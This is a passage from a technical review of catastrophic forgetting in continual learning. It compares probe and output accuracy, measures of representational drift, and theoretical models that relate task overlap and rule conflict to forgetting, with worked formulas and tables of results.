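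The gap between output and probe was wider in longer sequences. Davari and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and tested the network on the first task after it had learned all ten. Before it learned the other nine, its accuracy on the first task was about 82% under every method. The table includes learning without forgetting (LwF), which stores no old images. LwF saves a copy of the network before each new task, then trains the network to keep giving the copy's old-task answers on the new images.

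| Method | Output accuracy on task 1 | Probe accuracy on task 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| LwF | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| Replay, 5 images per class | 52.1% | 74.2% |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 61.3% | 76.0% |

Compared with no protection, the larger replay store raised output accuracy by 40 percentage points and probe accuracy by 11. The effect of network size was also much clearer in probe accuracy. Making the unprotected network four times as wide raised probe accuracy from 64.8% to 70.5%, but output accuracy only from 20.8% to 21.2%.

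The strongest argument on this side is that, in practice, a network with a good representation can recover an old task from a few examples. Davari and colleagues trained a network with no protection against forgetting, using a loss that pulls images of the same class together. After training, they averaged the representations of five images from each class and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. This gave 48.0% accuracy on the first task, close to the 52.1% for replay with the same number of stored images, even though the network never trained on the old images again.

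Hess and colleagues accept that probes recover much of the lost accuracy, but dispute what this means. A probe measures how useful a representation is for task A now, not how much of that usefulness came from training on task A. A probe would probably separate cats from deer fairly well even on a network trained only on several sets of other animals.

They therefore propose relative forgetting, the share of what a network gained from a task that it later lost:

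$$\text{relative forgetting}=\frac{\text{accuracy just after the task}-\text{accuracy now}}{\text{accuracy just after the task}-\text{accuracy just before the task}}$$

Suppose a five-class task comes sixth in a sequence. Output accuracy on the task is 20% before training on it, 85% after, and 25% some tasks later. A probe of the representation has accuracies of 70%, 85% and 72% at the same three points. The output gained 65 points from the task and then lost 60, while the representation gained 15 and lost 13. Relative forgetting, the loss divided by the gain, is 0.92 at the output and 0.87 in the representation. Both have lost nearly all they gained from the task, although the smaller absolute loss makes the representation look robust.

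Hess and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained on 19 tasks of five classes each from MiniImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. For the sixth task, for instance, both the output and the representation lost nearly all they had gained. For the first few tasks, however, relative forgetting was clearly lower in the representation than at the output.

To explain the exception, they trained more networks on the same sequence with one task left out, and probed them for the missing task. Right after a network learned a task, a probe for that task scored 12 to 23 points higher on it than on the network that had skipped the task. By the end of the sequence, the advantage had shrunk to between 0.1 and 2.3 points, with error margins of up to 1.5 points. So the networks could have learned what they retained about a task almost as well from the other tasks. The first tasks appear to be remembered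 better because they introduce features that every later task reinforces.

They also tested whether keeping the lost features would have helped. They saved a copy of the network after each task and trained a probe on the copies' combined representations, which together forget nothing. On a task that none of them had trained on, probe accuracy improved by 27.4% after the first task, compared with 9.3% for the ordinary network. The combined representation is much larger, which could help by itself, but the conclusion held when they reduced its size.

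*Diagnosing Catastrophe* (2023) partly defends the robust view. It also found that most of the accuracy loss over ten CIFAR-100 tasks came from the readout. It argued that features borrowed from other tasks can't fully explain this result, because probe accuracy jumps when the network trains on the task itself. Hess and colleagues saw the same jump but argue that later training removes it.

The two-task experiment on CIFAR-10 favours Davari and colleagues even by the relative measure. Ramasesh and colleagues also trained their linear classifier on ResNets with random weights, where it reached 42.0%. From that baseline, the ResNet's representation gained about 35 points from task A and lost about one of them, a relative forgetting of roughly 0.03. At the output, relative forgetting was about 0.31, with the 20% expected from guessing as the baseline. But this was the network's first task, where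 Hess and colleagues would expect a representation to look durable. Settling the matter would require training a network only on dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks, and then probing it for cats and deer.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Probe accuracy is the right measure for someone who has some old data and wants to restore an old task, because it doesn't matter to them where the useful features came from. For someone who wants to know whether a network keeps what it learns from each task, Hess and colleagues have the better argument, at least for tasks after the first few. Neither measure replaces F, because a user who relies on the old head loses the full 21 points in the ResNet experiment, however good the representation is.

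Hess and colleagues also found lower relative forgetting with replay than with unprotected training, but probe accuracy just after each task averaged 81.5% with replay, compared with 86.0% without protection. Networks trained with replay may therefore have forgotten less partly because they had learned less in the first place. LwF learned almost as well as unprotected training (85.2%) and was clearly better at keeping task-specific features.

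### A measure of drift that allows for a new readout

Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, propose a measure of drift that, unlike CKA, ignores uneven stretching. Let h(x) be a layer's representation of input x just after the network learned a task, and h′(x) its representation of the same input several tasks later. Their representation discrepancy is

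$$D=\min_T\;\max_x\;\lVert h(x)-T\,h'(x)\rVert$$

where T can be any linear map and x runs over the task's training inputs. In words, one applies whatever linear map best restores the old representation, and then measures the error on the worst input. If D is zero, a probe can do exactly as well as before, because it can apply T and then the old readout. Rotating or stretching the points therefore gives a discrepancy of zero, while deleting a coordinate does not.

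D still depends on scale. In the four-point example from the previous section, deleting the second coordinate gives a D of 1. If that coordinate were ten times smaller to begin with, deleting it would give a D of only 0.1, though the task is lost either way. A small D is therefore reassuring only if it is small compared with the distance from the points to the boundary between the classes.

D is hard to analyse directly, so Kim and colleagues proved an upper bound on it:

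$$D\le \mu\,c\,S\;\frac{\omega^2+\omega}{\omega^2+1}$$

S is the length of the layer's largest activation vector on the task, and μ and c are constants that describe the network at the end of the task. ω is how far the layer below has moved since then, divided by the length of that layer's largest activation vector. As ω grows, the fraction rises from 0 to slightly above 1, then settles back towards 1. The bound therefore has a forgetting phase, in which it rises with each new task, and a saturation phase, in which further tasks barely change it. These phases depend on the assumption that ω grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Earlier theory shows that it grows no faster than that, but Kim and colleagues had to assume that it grows no slower.

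Their experiments fit the theory fairly well. They trained ResNets on 50 small tasks, drawn from either CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and probed for the first task throughout. Probe accuracy fell for about ten tasks and then levelled off, with the network still holding much information about the first task. Hess and colleagues argue that later tasks keep refreshing shared features, which would also produce a plateau. On CIFAR-100, later layers lost more and levelled off sooner, and wider networks levelled off later, consistent with a further bound on the speed of saturation.

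Across the nine blocks of the CIFAR-100 network, the loss in probe accuracy rose almost linearly with S. S could be useful for prediction because it can be measured before any later task begins. But S also rose almost linearly with depth, and nine blocks of one architecture aren't enough to tell which of the two matters. The scale of S is also arbitrary. In the simple networks that the theory describes, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next doubles S in the first of the two without changing the network's output. The relation might therefore hold across the layers of one network but fail across networks.

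### Fast loss of behaviour, slow loss of representations

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long representations last after a model stops using them. They trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar in which each hidden symbol can expand in several interchangeable ways, like synonyms. They then fine-tuned the models on data that contained nothing new and used only some of the expansions, for example three out of every six.

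The deleted expansions soon fell from half of all the expansions the models produced to almost none. Luo and colleagues tested the representations by swapping one expansion in a sequence for a deleted synonym and comparing the final-layer activations for the two versions. A similarity near 1 means that the model still treats the two as equivalent. The similarity fell only after orders of magnitude more training than the models needed to stop producing the deleted expansions. Until then, the models could still use a deleted expansion in their input to predict what came next.

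This similarity compares two inputs at one time rather than one input at two times, so it doesn't quite measure drift. Both activations could change together while their similarity stayed at 1. It does show that the model still recognized the synonyms, and a linear probe gave the same result.

The two losses depend differently on the learning rate, η. The models were trained with Adam, a method that makes each update to a weight roughly η in size, whatever the size of the gradient. If successive updates all push in the same direction, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If they fluctuate at random, they partly cancel, and the distance is only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a weight by a given amount therefore scales as

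$$t_{\text{steady push}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{random drift}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned at three learning rates (η), the highest ten times the lowest. The time until the deleted expansions disappeared from the output scaled as 1/η, and the time until the representations changed scaled as 1/η². At a tenth of the learning rate, the output would therefore take ten times as long to change and the representations a hundred times as long. Two models could show the same forgetting in their output but retain very different amounts of knowledge, depending only on the learning rate and the length of training.

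Another test supports the idea that random drift causes the slow decay of the representations. Luo and colleagues changed the training loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of any option that was already unlikely enough. The deleted expansions then levelled off at a low rate, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. Pulling the weights back towards their pre-fine-tuning values slowed the decay, and could prevent it, without changing how fast the behaviour disappeared.

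They found a similar separation in a small transformer trained on English and French text and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before step 100, but its ability to tell coherent French from shuffled French declined only after about step 100. It recovered French immediately if French returned to the training data before then, but relearned it much more slowly if French returned later. In two open code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the separation appeared only in some cases.

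These experiments narrow the range of data without teaching a new task. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models on new grammar rules, the models forgot and then relearned, a pattern the researchers leave for later work. The 1/η² law may therefore not apply when a network is trained on cats and then on trucks, because the new task could push the representations steadily in one direction.

### When drift costs accuracy, and when the readout is at fault

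Large drift can leave old answers intact, as in Si and Qin's replay networks, and a model can stop giving its old answers while it still holds the information, as in the experiments by Luo and colleagues. The connection between drift and forgetting is tightest when the head stays fixed. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) works it out for language models. Let U be the head's weight matrix, and e the change in the representation of one input. The head's raw scores then change by exactly Ue, and the loss on that input changes by at most

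$$\sqrt{2}\;\lVert U\rVert\;\lVert e\rVert$$

where ‖U‖ is the most that the head can stretch any vector. With a fixed head, then, small drift guarantees a small change in loss. Large drift guarantees nothing, because the actual change depends on direction. For a small e, it is approximately the dot product of e with the gradient g, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Suppose g has length 2. Drift of length 0.1 along g raises the loss by about 0.2, while drift ten times as large but perpendicular to g changes it very little. Even a higher loss need not produce a wrong answer, because the answer changes only when another option overtakes the correct one.

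Drift should therefore predict forgetting best when the old task's output head is frozen, nothing protects the old task, and the measurements come from the same layer of the same network at different times. Under these conditions, more drift means more damage if its direction stays roughly constant. The relation should weaken when replay updates the head, and when the measurements come from different layers, architectures or training methods, because the share of drift in harmful directions may differ.

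*RL's Razor* (2025) compared language models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers of its own, with models fine-tuned to imitate given answers. At similar accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement-learning models changed less internally, keeping a neighbour-based similarity of 0.94 to the original model, and they also forgot less. The similar accuracy rules out the explanation that they forgot less merely because they had learned less. But the two kinds of training differ in other ways, and the study's preferred predictor of forgetting is the change in the model's outputs on the new task, measured by KL divergence, rather than internal similarity.

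*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) tested how much of the accuracy loss comes from misalignment between a network's representation and its readout. After networks had learned two tasks in sequence, it left them unchanged and used a linear map to translate the new representation back into the old one for the readout. This restored most of the accuracy on the first task. Recovery was incomplete with every method except LwF, so misalignment explained most but not all of the loss.

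*Putting a Face to Forgetting* offers an account of the part that doesn't come back. It treats a representation as a sum of features, each with its own direction and strength, and defines the capacity of feature i as

$$C_i=\frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}$$

where φᵢ is the vector for feature i and the sum runs over all the features in the layer, including i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. If two features of equal strength turn until they are 60 degrees apart, the capacity of each falls to 0.8. If one of them also fades to half its strength, its capacity falls to 0.5. If all the features rotate together, their capacities stay the same and a new readout can recover everything. But when features crowd together or fade, they interfere with one another, and a new readout can't fully repair that.

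A toy experiment supports this. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features so they could track each one through training. Features that were both weak and overlapping lost strength fastest, while strong ones often survived despite the overlap. CKA gives little weight to weak directions, so it would tend to miss such losses.

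These measures of drift can't predict forgetting if they are computed at the end of training on task B, because the forgetting has already happened. Anyone with labelled task-A images can get F directly by testing the network on them, which takes less effort than computing CKA. Drift can still help explain the forgetting, or hint at it when the old images have no labels, since CKA doesn't need them.

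To show that drift forecasts forgetting, one would have to measure drift after the first few updates on task B, use it to predict the final value of F, and check the prediction on held-out task pairs. The English and French experiment suggests one way this could fail. Within the first 100 steps, the model had already stopped producing French, although its grasp of French looked almost intact.

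## Why theory ties forgetting to shared features and conflicting rules

The frozen-feature model is the simplest theory of how task overlap leads to forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues built it after finding that the later layers change most. In this model, the network trains normally on task A. Its representations then stay fixed, so training on task B changes only the weights of a readout that both tasks share.

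Let g(x) be the representation of an input x, and θ the vector of readout weights, so that the output is f(x) = θ · g(x). One step of gradient descent on task B changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\sum_{x'} e(x')\,g(x')$$

where x′ runs over the task-B training examples, η is the learning rate, and e(x′) is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. If the loss is half the squared error, e(x′) is simply the output minus the target. The output for a task-A input x then changes by

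$$\Delta f(x)=-\eta\sum_{x'}\big[g(x)\cdot g(x')\big]\,e(x')$$

Each term is the overlap between an old input and a new one, multiplied by the error on the new one. If all the overlaps are zero, training on task B changes no answers on task A, so forgetting in this model requires overlap. But overlap alone doesn't guarantee forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues give the example of a task B with exactly the same data as task A. The overlap is complete, but the network already fits the data, so the errors are close to zero and further training does no harm. Terms with opposite signs can also cancel.

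One test of the model used a small network that first learned to tell cars from planes and then cats from horses. When the frozen representations of cats and horses were rotated far from those of cars and planes before the second task, the network forgot much less. Its readout weights still changed considerably during the second task, so a large change in weights need not cause forgetting.

### Two examples and one angle

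The smallest case has one example per task. Task A's example has the representation a = (1, 0) and the target 1. Task B's example has a unit-length representation b at an angle φ to a, and its target y is either 1 or −1. The overlap between the representations is c = a · b = cos φ.

Starting from zero weights, gradient descent on task A ends at θ = a, which gives an output of 1 on A and c on B. Training on B can move θ only along b, and it stops when the output on B equals y. The new weights are therefore

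$$\theta_{\text{new}}=a+(y-c)\,b$$

which is also the smallest change in weights that fits B. The output on A is now 1 + c(y − c). Most theories measure forgetting by the rise in squared error on task A, written here as F_sq to distinguish it from the drop in accuracy, F. In this case it is

$$F_{\text{sq}}=c^2\,(y-c)^2$$

| Angle between the examples | Overlap c | F_sq if B's target is 1 | F_sq if B's target is −1 |
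|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With complete overlap, forgetting is either zero or the maximum possible in this case, depending only on task B's target. If that target is −1, task B requires the opposite answer for the same representation, so learning it changes the output on A from 1 to −1.

The formula multiplies the squared overlap by (y − c)², which is the squared error on task B before any training on it. When both tasks have the target 1, more overlap makes this initial error smaller, because what the network learned from A already helps with B. Forgetting therefore peaks at c = 0.5. When the targets are opposite, more overlap makes the initial error larger, so forgetting keeps rising up to full overlap.

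Even in this example, squared error can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the sign of the output is the network's answer. With matching targets and c = 0.5, the output on A rises from 1 to 1.25, which counts as forgetting under squared error although the answer is still correct. With opposite targets, the answer on A becomes wrong only when c exceeds about 0.62, an angle of less than 52 degrees. A theoretical curve for squared error may therefore look quite different from an experimental curve for accuracy.

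### Relevant features and rule similarity

Real tasks have many examples, and their representations may overlap in directions that neither task uses for its answers. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, separate these kinds of overlap. Suppose each task has P training examples and the last hidden layer has N units. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two tasks' matrices of representations, with one row per example, and let Π₁ and Π₂ be the projections onto the subspaces that those rows span. Each task i also has a rule vector,

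$$V_i=\sqrt{N}\,X_i^\top\big(X_iX_i^\top\big)^{-1}\frac{Y_i}{\lVert Y_i\rVert}$$

where Yᵢ lists the task's targets. Apart from its scale, this is the smallest readout that fits task i on its own. A further matrix describes what the two tasks' representations have in common:

$$S=\frac{1}{2N}\Big(\Pi_2X_1^\top X_1\Pi_2+\Pi_1X_2^\top X_2\Pi_1\Big)$$

With these definitions, forgetting of the first task immediately after the second is

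$$F_{\text{sq}}=2\,(\gamma_{\text{RF}}-\gamma_{\text{rule}}),\qquad \gamma_{\text{RF}}=V_2^\top S\,V_2,\qquad \gamma_{\text{rule}}=V_2^\top S\,V_1$$

The first quantity, γ_RF (relevant-feature similarity), is high when the tasks' rules rely on directions that both tasks' representations share. The second, γ_rule (rule similarity), is high when the rules also agree within those directions. Shan and colleagues call the difference between γ_RF and γ_rule "conflict". They normalize F_sq so that a value of 1 equals the error of a network that always outputs zero.

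The two-example case satisfies the formula. There V₁ is proportional to a and V₂ to yb, which gives

$$\gamma_{\text{RF}}=\frac{c^2+c^4}{2},\qquad \gamma_{\text{rule}}=y\,c^3$$

Twice the difference is c² + c⁴ − 2yc³, which equals c²(y − c)² because y² = 1. At complete overlap, γ_RF is 1 for any target, but γ_rule depends on whether the targets match. It is 1 for matching targets, so F_sq is 0, and −1 for opposite targets, so F_sq is 4.

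Shan and colleagues get this simple formula by assuming an infinitely wide network whose hidden-layer weights stay at their random starting values. Both tasks share one readout, and a strong penalty on weight changes means that training on task B makes the smallest change that fits the task exactly. They also assume that the tasks are symmetric, so their order doesn't matter. The main behaviour stays the same in their full theory, which lets the hidden weights change.

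They also define a plain measure of overlap that ignores the targets:

$$\gamma_{\text{feature}}=\frac{1}{P}\,\text{Tr}(\Pi_1\Pi_2)$$

This is the subspace overlap described earlier, computed over all the directions that the training examples span. To find out which measure matters, they built tasks from CIFAR-100 photographs with random labels. In each task, some photographs were targets, labelled 1 or −1, and the rest were distractors, labelled 0. They varied how many photographs and how many targets the tasks shared, and how many of the shared targets changed sign.

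Forgetting right after the second task closely followed 2(γ_RF − γ_rule) and did not depend on γ_feature. Two tasks can share nearly all their distractors, which makes their representations overlap heavily, while sharing little that their rules rely on. The result is a good reason to doubt any measure of overlap that uses only the inputs, although random labels are not much like a natural task. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026) suggests the same cause in a more practical setting. Five of 80 task pairs did most of the damage, which the study attributes to overlapping representations that require different actions.

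The formula also held when Shan and colleagues applied it to standard benchmarks. In benchmarks that split a dataset's classes between tasks, γ_rule was close to zero, so forgetting was roughly 2γ_RF. Someone who studied only split benchmarks could therefore find that overlap in relevant features predicts forgetting well, and miss the effect of the rules.

Conflict is less informative about long sequences. Over many tasks, Shan and colleagues found that forgetting of the first task approximately follows

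$$F_t\approx F_{\max}\big(1-e^{-(t-1)/\tau}\big)$$

where t is the number of tasks learned so far and τ sets how gradually forgetting builds up. Suppose F_sq is 0.04 after the second task. If τ is 1, forgetting levels off at about 0.06, but if τ is 10 it eventually reaches about 0.42. Among sequences with little conflict, τ was larger when γ_RF was small. Very different tasks may thus do little damage one at a time but a lot in the long run, while similar tasks reach their limit quickly. A study of two-task sequences would miss this.

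### Separate heads and a sudden transition

With one head per task, shared features don't necessarily cause conflict, because each head can use them differently. Ramasesh and colleagues extended their model to this case by inserting a trainable linear layer between the frozen features and the heads. They assume task B's head is trained first and then frozen. The change in task A's output is then proportional to both the feature overlap and the dot product of the two heads' weights. If the heads' weight vectors are perpendicular, task A's output does not change, even if the features overlap completely.

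Shan and colleagues analysed a multi-head network with one hidden layer, in which a strong penalty keeps changes to the hidden weights as small as possible. The outcome depends on the load α = P/N, the number of training examples per hidden unit.

| Load | What changes during task B | Forgetting of task A | Task B on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Only the new head | None | Works, except as the load nears 1 |
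| Between 1 and a critical value α_c | Hidden layer, only in directions that A's head ignores | None | Fails completely |
| Above α_c | Hidden layer, including directions that A's head uses | Some | Works moderately well |

The critical load depends on a further measure of similarity:

$$\alpha_c=\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{sim}}^2},\qquad \gamma_{\text{sim}}=\gamma_{\text{feature}}+\cos(V_1,V_2)-\frac{V_1^\top\Pi_2V_1}{\lVert V_1\rVert^2}$$

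γ_sim is 1 for identical tasks, near 0 for unrelated tasks, and −1 for tasks with the same features but opposite rules. If γ_sim is negative, the network never reaches the case in the last row of the table. For two examples at an angle, γ_sim is yc.

They tested the transition on MNIST handwritten digits, with some of the pixels shuffled for the second task. With 5% shuffled, γ_sim was 0.81 and the predicted critical load was 1.51. With 15% shuffled, the figures were 0.56 and 3.19. A network with two examples per hidden unit is above the critical load for the more similar pair of tasks, so it forgets some of task A but learns task B. On the less similar pair, it remembers task A perfectly and fits the training data for task B, but learns nothing about task B that works on new inputs. Greater similarity goes with more forgetting here, but also with much better performance on task B.

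Networks trained by ordinary gradient descent showed the same three kinds of behaviour. However, the total failure on task B depends on the very strong penalty. When Shan and colleagues weakened the penalty for two dissimilar tasks, an intermediate strength kept the test errors on both tasks close to what a network would achieve by learning each one alone.

### Why some theories predict a peak and others a steady rise

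Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, conclude that forgetting increases as tasks align. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) approximates very wide networks, in which each weight moves so little that the output changes almost linearly with the weights. An input's feature vector is then the gradient of the output with respect to every weight, and it stays constant during training. The resulting model resembles the frozen-feature model, except that all the weights can change, not just those in the readout.

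Let the columns of V_A be perpendicular directions, each of length 1, that span task A's feature vectors, and let V_B do the same for task B. The NTK overlap matrix is V_AᵀV_B, and its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. For two tasks, Doan and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta\le\sigma_A^2\,\cos^2\theta_{\min}\,\lVert M_B\,r_B\rVert^2$$

Here Δ is the sum of squared changes in the network's predictions on task A, so improvements also count as forgetting. σ_A is the largest singular value of task A's feature matrix, and θ_min is the smallest angle between the subspaces. The vector r_B is task B's targets minus the network's predictions before training on B, and M_B rescales these errors according to the strength of task B's features.

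This bound depends on the initial error as well as the angle. In the two-example case with no weight decay, the cosine is c and the initial error is y − c, so the bound is exactly c²(y − c)². With matching targets, it peaks at an intermediate value of c. More alignment means more forgetting only if the initial error stays fixed as the tasks align, and with matching targets the error shrinks.

The assumption that the kernel stays constant is also strong. Doan and colleagues found that the kernel kept changing from task to task on MNIST, but stopped changing after the first task on a split version of CIFAR-100, where the training sets were small.

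Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning*, gives a formula that includes both the peak and the steady rise. In this model a few hidden variables generate both the inputs and the targets through random matrices. The correlation between the two tasks' input matrices is ρ_a, the feature similarity, and the correlation between their output matrices is ρ_b, which plays the role of rule similarity. A network with one linear layer, shared by both tasks, learns them in turn from unlimited data. If the inputs have many more dimensions than the hidden variables, average forgetting is

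$$F_{\text{sq}}=\rho_a^2\,\big(1-2\rho_a\rho_b+\rho_a^2\big)$$

on a scale where 1 puts the network back at its untrained performance. The factor in brackets is again the error on task B before training on it. The two-example case gives the same average if B's target is 1 with probability (1 + ρ_b)/2 and −1 otherwise.

| Rule similarity ρ_b | F_sq at ρ_a = 0.25 | At ρ_a = 0.5 | At ρ_a = 0.75 | At ρ_a = 1 |
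|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 2.00 |

Only the first row has a peak at intermediate feature similarity, because in this model a peak requires almost identical rules. Setting the derivative to zero shows that forgetting rises steadily with feature similarity unless ρ_b exceeds √8/3, or about 0.94. Forgetting is worst at intermediate similarity only if ρ_b exceeds about 0.96, which in the version with random targets means that task B reverses no more than about 2% of the answers.

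Hiratani tested the predictions using a one-hidden-layer network on a modified MNIST task. Shuffling the pixels, which makes the features less similar, left performance on the first task high. Changing the outputs required for the same digits reduced first-task performance to below chance. When the tasks had nearly identical rules, intermediate feature similarity did cause the most forgetting, but this peak disappeared after long training.

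To apply the formula to a single-head network before training on task B, one would need to measure the overlap between the tasks and the current network's error on task B. In class-incremental learning, task B's classes are all new, so this error is probably high whatever the overlap, and forgetting should rise with overlap. If the possible answers stay the same and only the inputs change, a similar task B may start with a low error, which makes a peak in forgetting more plausible. The initial error is less useful in a multi-head network, because task B's head starts with random weights.

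Another reason for the disagreement is that "dissimilar" does not always mean "perpendicular". Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, study linear regression in which the second task has the same targets as the first, but with its inputs rotated at random within a randomly chosen share, α, of the dimensions. (This α is unrelated to the load.) They derive the worst forgetting over all possible data for the first task, averaged over rotations. If the model has far more weights than the data have dimensions, the result is

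$$\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2$$

after normalization. It equals the two-example formula with matching targets and c = 1 − α, so it peaks at 0.0625 when half the dimensions rotate. If the model has only as many weights as the data have dimensions, the result is 2α. Forgetting then increases steadily as the tasks become less similar.

This happens because two random directions in p-dimensional space have a cosine of about 1/√p in magnitude. When p is very large, they are almost perpendicular, so a completely rotated task barely overlaps with the old one. When p is 2, they are about 45 degrees apart on average, and even the least similar task that a random rotation can produce overlaps substantially with the first. If the data fill every dimension available to the weights, any change for task B affects task A.

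The peak appears only when there are many spare weights. With ten weights per data dimension, the full formula gives 0.12 for a complete rotation and 0.06 for a half rotation. With twenty, the two values are about equal. Results for networks trained on shuffled digits were broadly similar, with a clear peak in a wide network and a weaker one in a narrow network.

*Formalizing Forgetting* predicts that its bounds on forgetting never fall as tasks become less similar, which is the opposite of what Doan and colleagues conclude. It measures similarity by the gap between tasks rather than the overlap of their features. Both results are upper bounds, so actual forgetting can be well below either. A bound that grows with the gap is therefore consistent with zero forgetting for tasks with perpendicular features, but it gives no reason to expect it.

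### Networks that learn new features

*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) allows the features to change. A "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network, then those of a second teacher, with a separate head for each. The inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution, and the student sees each one only once. In the simplest version, each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two, enough to copy both teachers perfectly. Feature similarity is the cosine between the teachers' input weights.

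The student forgot most when this cosine was intermediate. When the teachers were perpendicular, the error on the first task stayed flat at first and then rose a little. When their input weights were identical, the student forgot quickly at first, but its error soon levelled off fairly low. Lee and colleagues derived equations that predict these curves when the inputs have very many dimensions, and simulations with 10,000 input dimensions agreed closely.

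The curve resembles c²(1 − c)², but the suggested reason differs. With frozen features, perpendicular tasks avoid forgetting because training on one does not affect the other. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student with perpendicular teachers can devote a separate hidden unit to each, and that correlated teachers are harder to tell apart. The two theories propose different mechanisms, so their agreement about the peak is not strong evidence for either one.

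They also simulated much wider networks and varied the similarity of the teachers' readouts. At most levels of readout similarity, forgetting was still worst when feature similarity was intermediate. When they held the sum of the two similarities constant, forgetting was worst if the two were about equal. In Hiratani's model, by contrast, forgetting is worst when feature similarity is high and readout similarity is low. The separate heads probably account for much of the difference, because each can learn its own rule for the shared features.

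The result also depended on when forgetting was measured. Perpendicular features with identical readouts gave the lowest peak forgetting during training, but identical tasks gave the least forgetting in the long run. A student that relearns the same task with a new head may get worse at it before it recovers.

| Model | What training on B changes | Readout | Other assumptions | Effect of more feature overlap |
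|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramasesh and colleagues | Readout only | Shared | Features frozen after task A | Depends on the errors on B; no forgetting at zero overlap |
| Doan and colleagues | All weights, slightly | Shared | Very wide network, constant kernel | Upper bound rises if the initial error is fixed |
| Shan and colleagues, simplified | Readout only | Shared | Infinite width, symmetric tasks, smallest weight change | More forgetting if the overlap is relevant and the rules differ |
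| Hiratani | One linear layer | Shared | Few hidden variables, random tasks, unlimited data | Steady rise unless the rules are nearly identical |
| Goldfarb and colleagues | One linear layer | Shared | Same targets, randomly rotated inputs | Peak with many spare weights, steady fall with none |
| Lee and colleagues | Features and heads | One per task | Random inputs, each seen once | Peak at intermediate overlap |

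Real networks often fall between frozen features and the freely changing ones of Lee and colleagues. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) varies how much a network's features change during training. It finds that networks forget little when their features stay nearly fixed and much more when their features change substantially, with a transition between the two that depends on task similarity. Strong feature learning helped only when the tasks were highly similar. A prediction from the frozen-feature model may therefore hold for one pair of tasks and fail for another in the same network.

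*Putting a Face to Forgetting* extends parts of the argument to features that can change, using a toy model in which task B trains both the feature vectors and the readout. A feature that is inactive throughout task B is not updated, so forgetting is lowest when the tasks use completely separate features. A feature's contribution to a task is the average product of its activity and the target, so it is positive if the feature tends to accompany positive targets. Forgetting is worst when a feature is strongly active in both tasks but contributes with opposite signs. This is the same conflict between rules as before, but it now damages the features as well as the readout.

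A shared feature can also degrade without any direct conflict between the tasks. If it is active in task B but irrelevant to the answers, training on task B does nothing to preserve it. Weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks the weights during training, can weaken even an inactive feature, so a network can forget task A even if the two tasks have no features in common.

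## Tests of whether task overlap forecasts forgetting

The theories in the previous section make conflicting predictions about whether overlap between tasks increases or reduces forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues found both effects in their experiments. In one experiment, a network first learned to tell apart two CIFAR-10 classes, either two animals or two vehicles, and then learned another pair of animals or vehicles. A network that had learned deer and dog forgot less after learning a similar pair, cat and horse, than after learning plane and car.

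In the other experiment, the first task's four classes were deer, dog, ship and truck. When the network then learned cat and horse, it lost more accuracy on deer and dog than on ship and truck. When it learned two vehicle classes instead, it lost more on ship and truck. This time, the old classes most similar to the new ones lost the most accuracy. The pattern held in VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, except that in VGG the truck class behaved like the animal classes.

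### A peak that could explain both results

Ramasesh and colleagues explain the reversal by proposing that forgetting peaks at intermediate overlap. Training a network only to distinguish deer from dogs doesn't push it to represent animals and vehicles differently, so any second task overlaps heavily with the first, and the slightly less similar one causes more forgetting. Training on all four classes separates animals from vehicles, so a new pair of animals overlaps little with ships and trucks.

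The two-example formula for matching targets, c²(1 − c)², where c is the overlap, shows how this could work. Suppose the overlap with deer and dog is 0.9 for a new pair of animals and 0.7 for a pair of vehicles. Learning the animals then causes forgetting of 0.008, and learning the vehicles causes forgetting of 0.044. If four-class training lowers the new animals' overlap to 0.6 with the old animals and 0.1 with the old vehicles, learning the new animals causes forgetting of 0.058 for the old animals and 0.008 for the old vehicles.

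These overlaps are invented. Ramasesh and colleagues reported no measured overlaps for these tasks and judged similarity by what the photographs show. Their two-class experiment compares the effects of two different second tasks, while their four-class experiment compares old classes within one network by the share of each class's images that the network classifies correctly. That share can stay high just because the network now labels too many images as that class.

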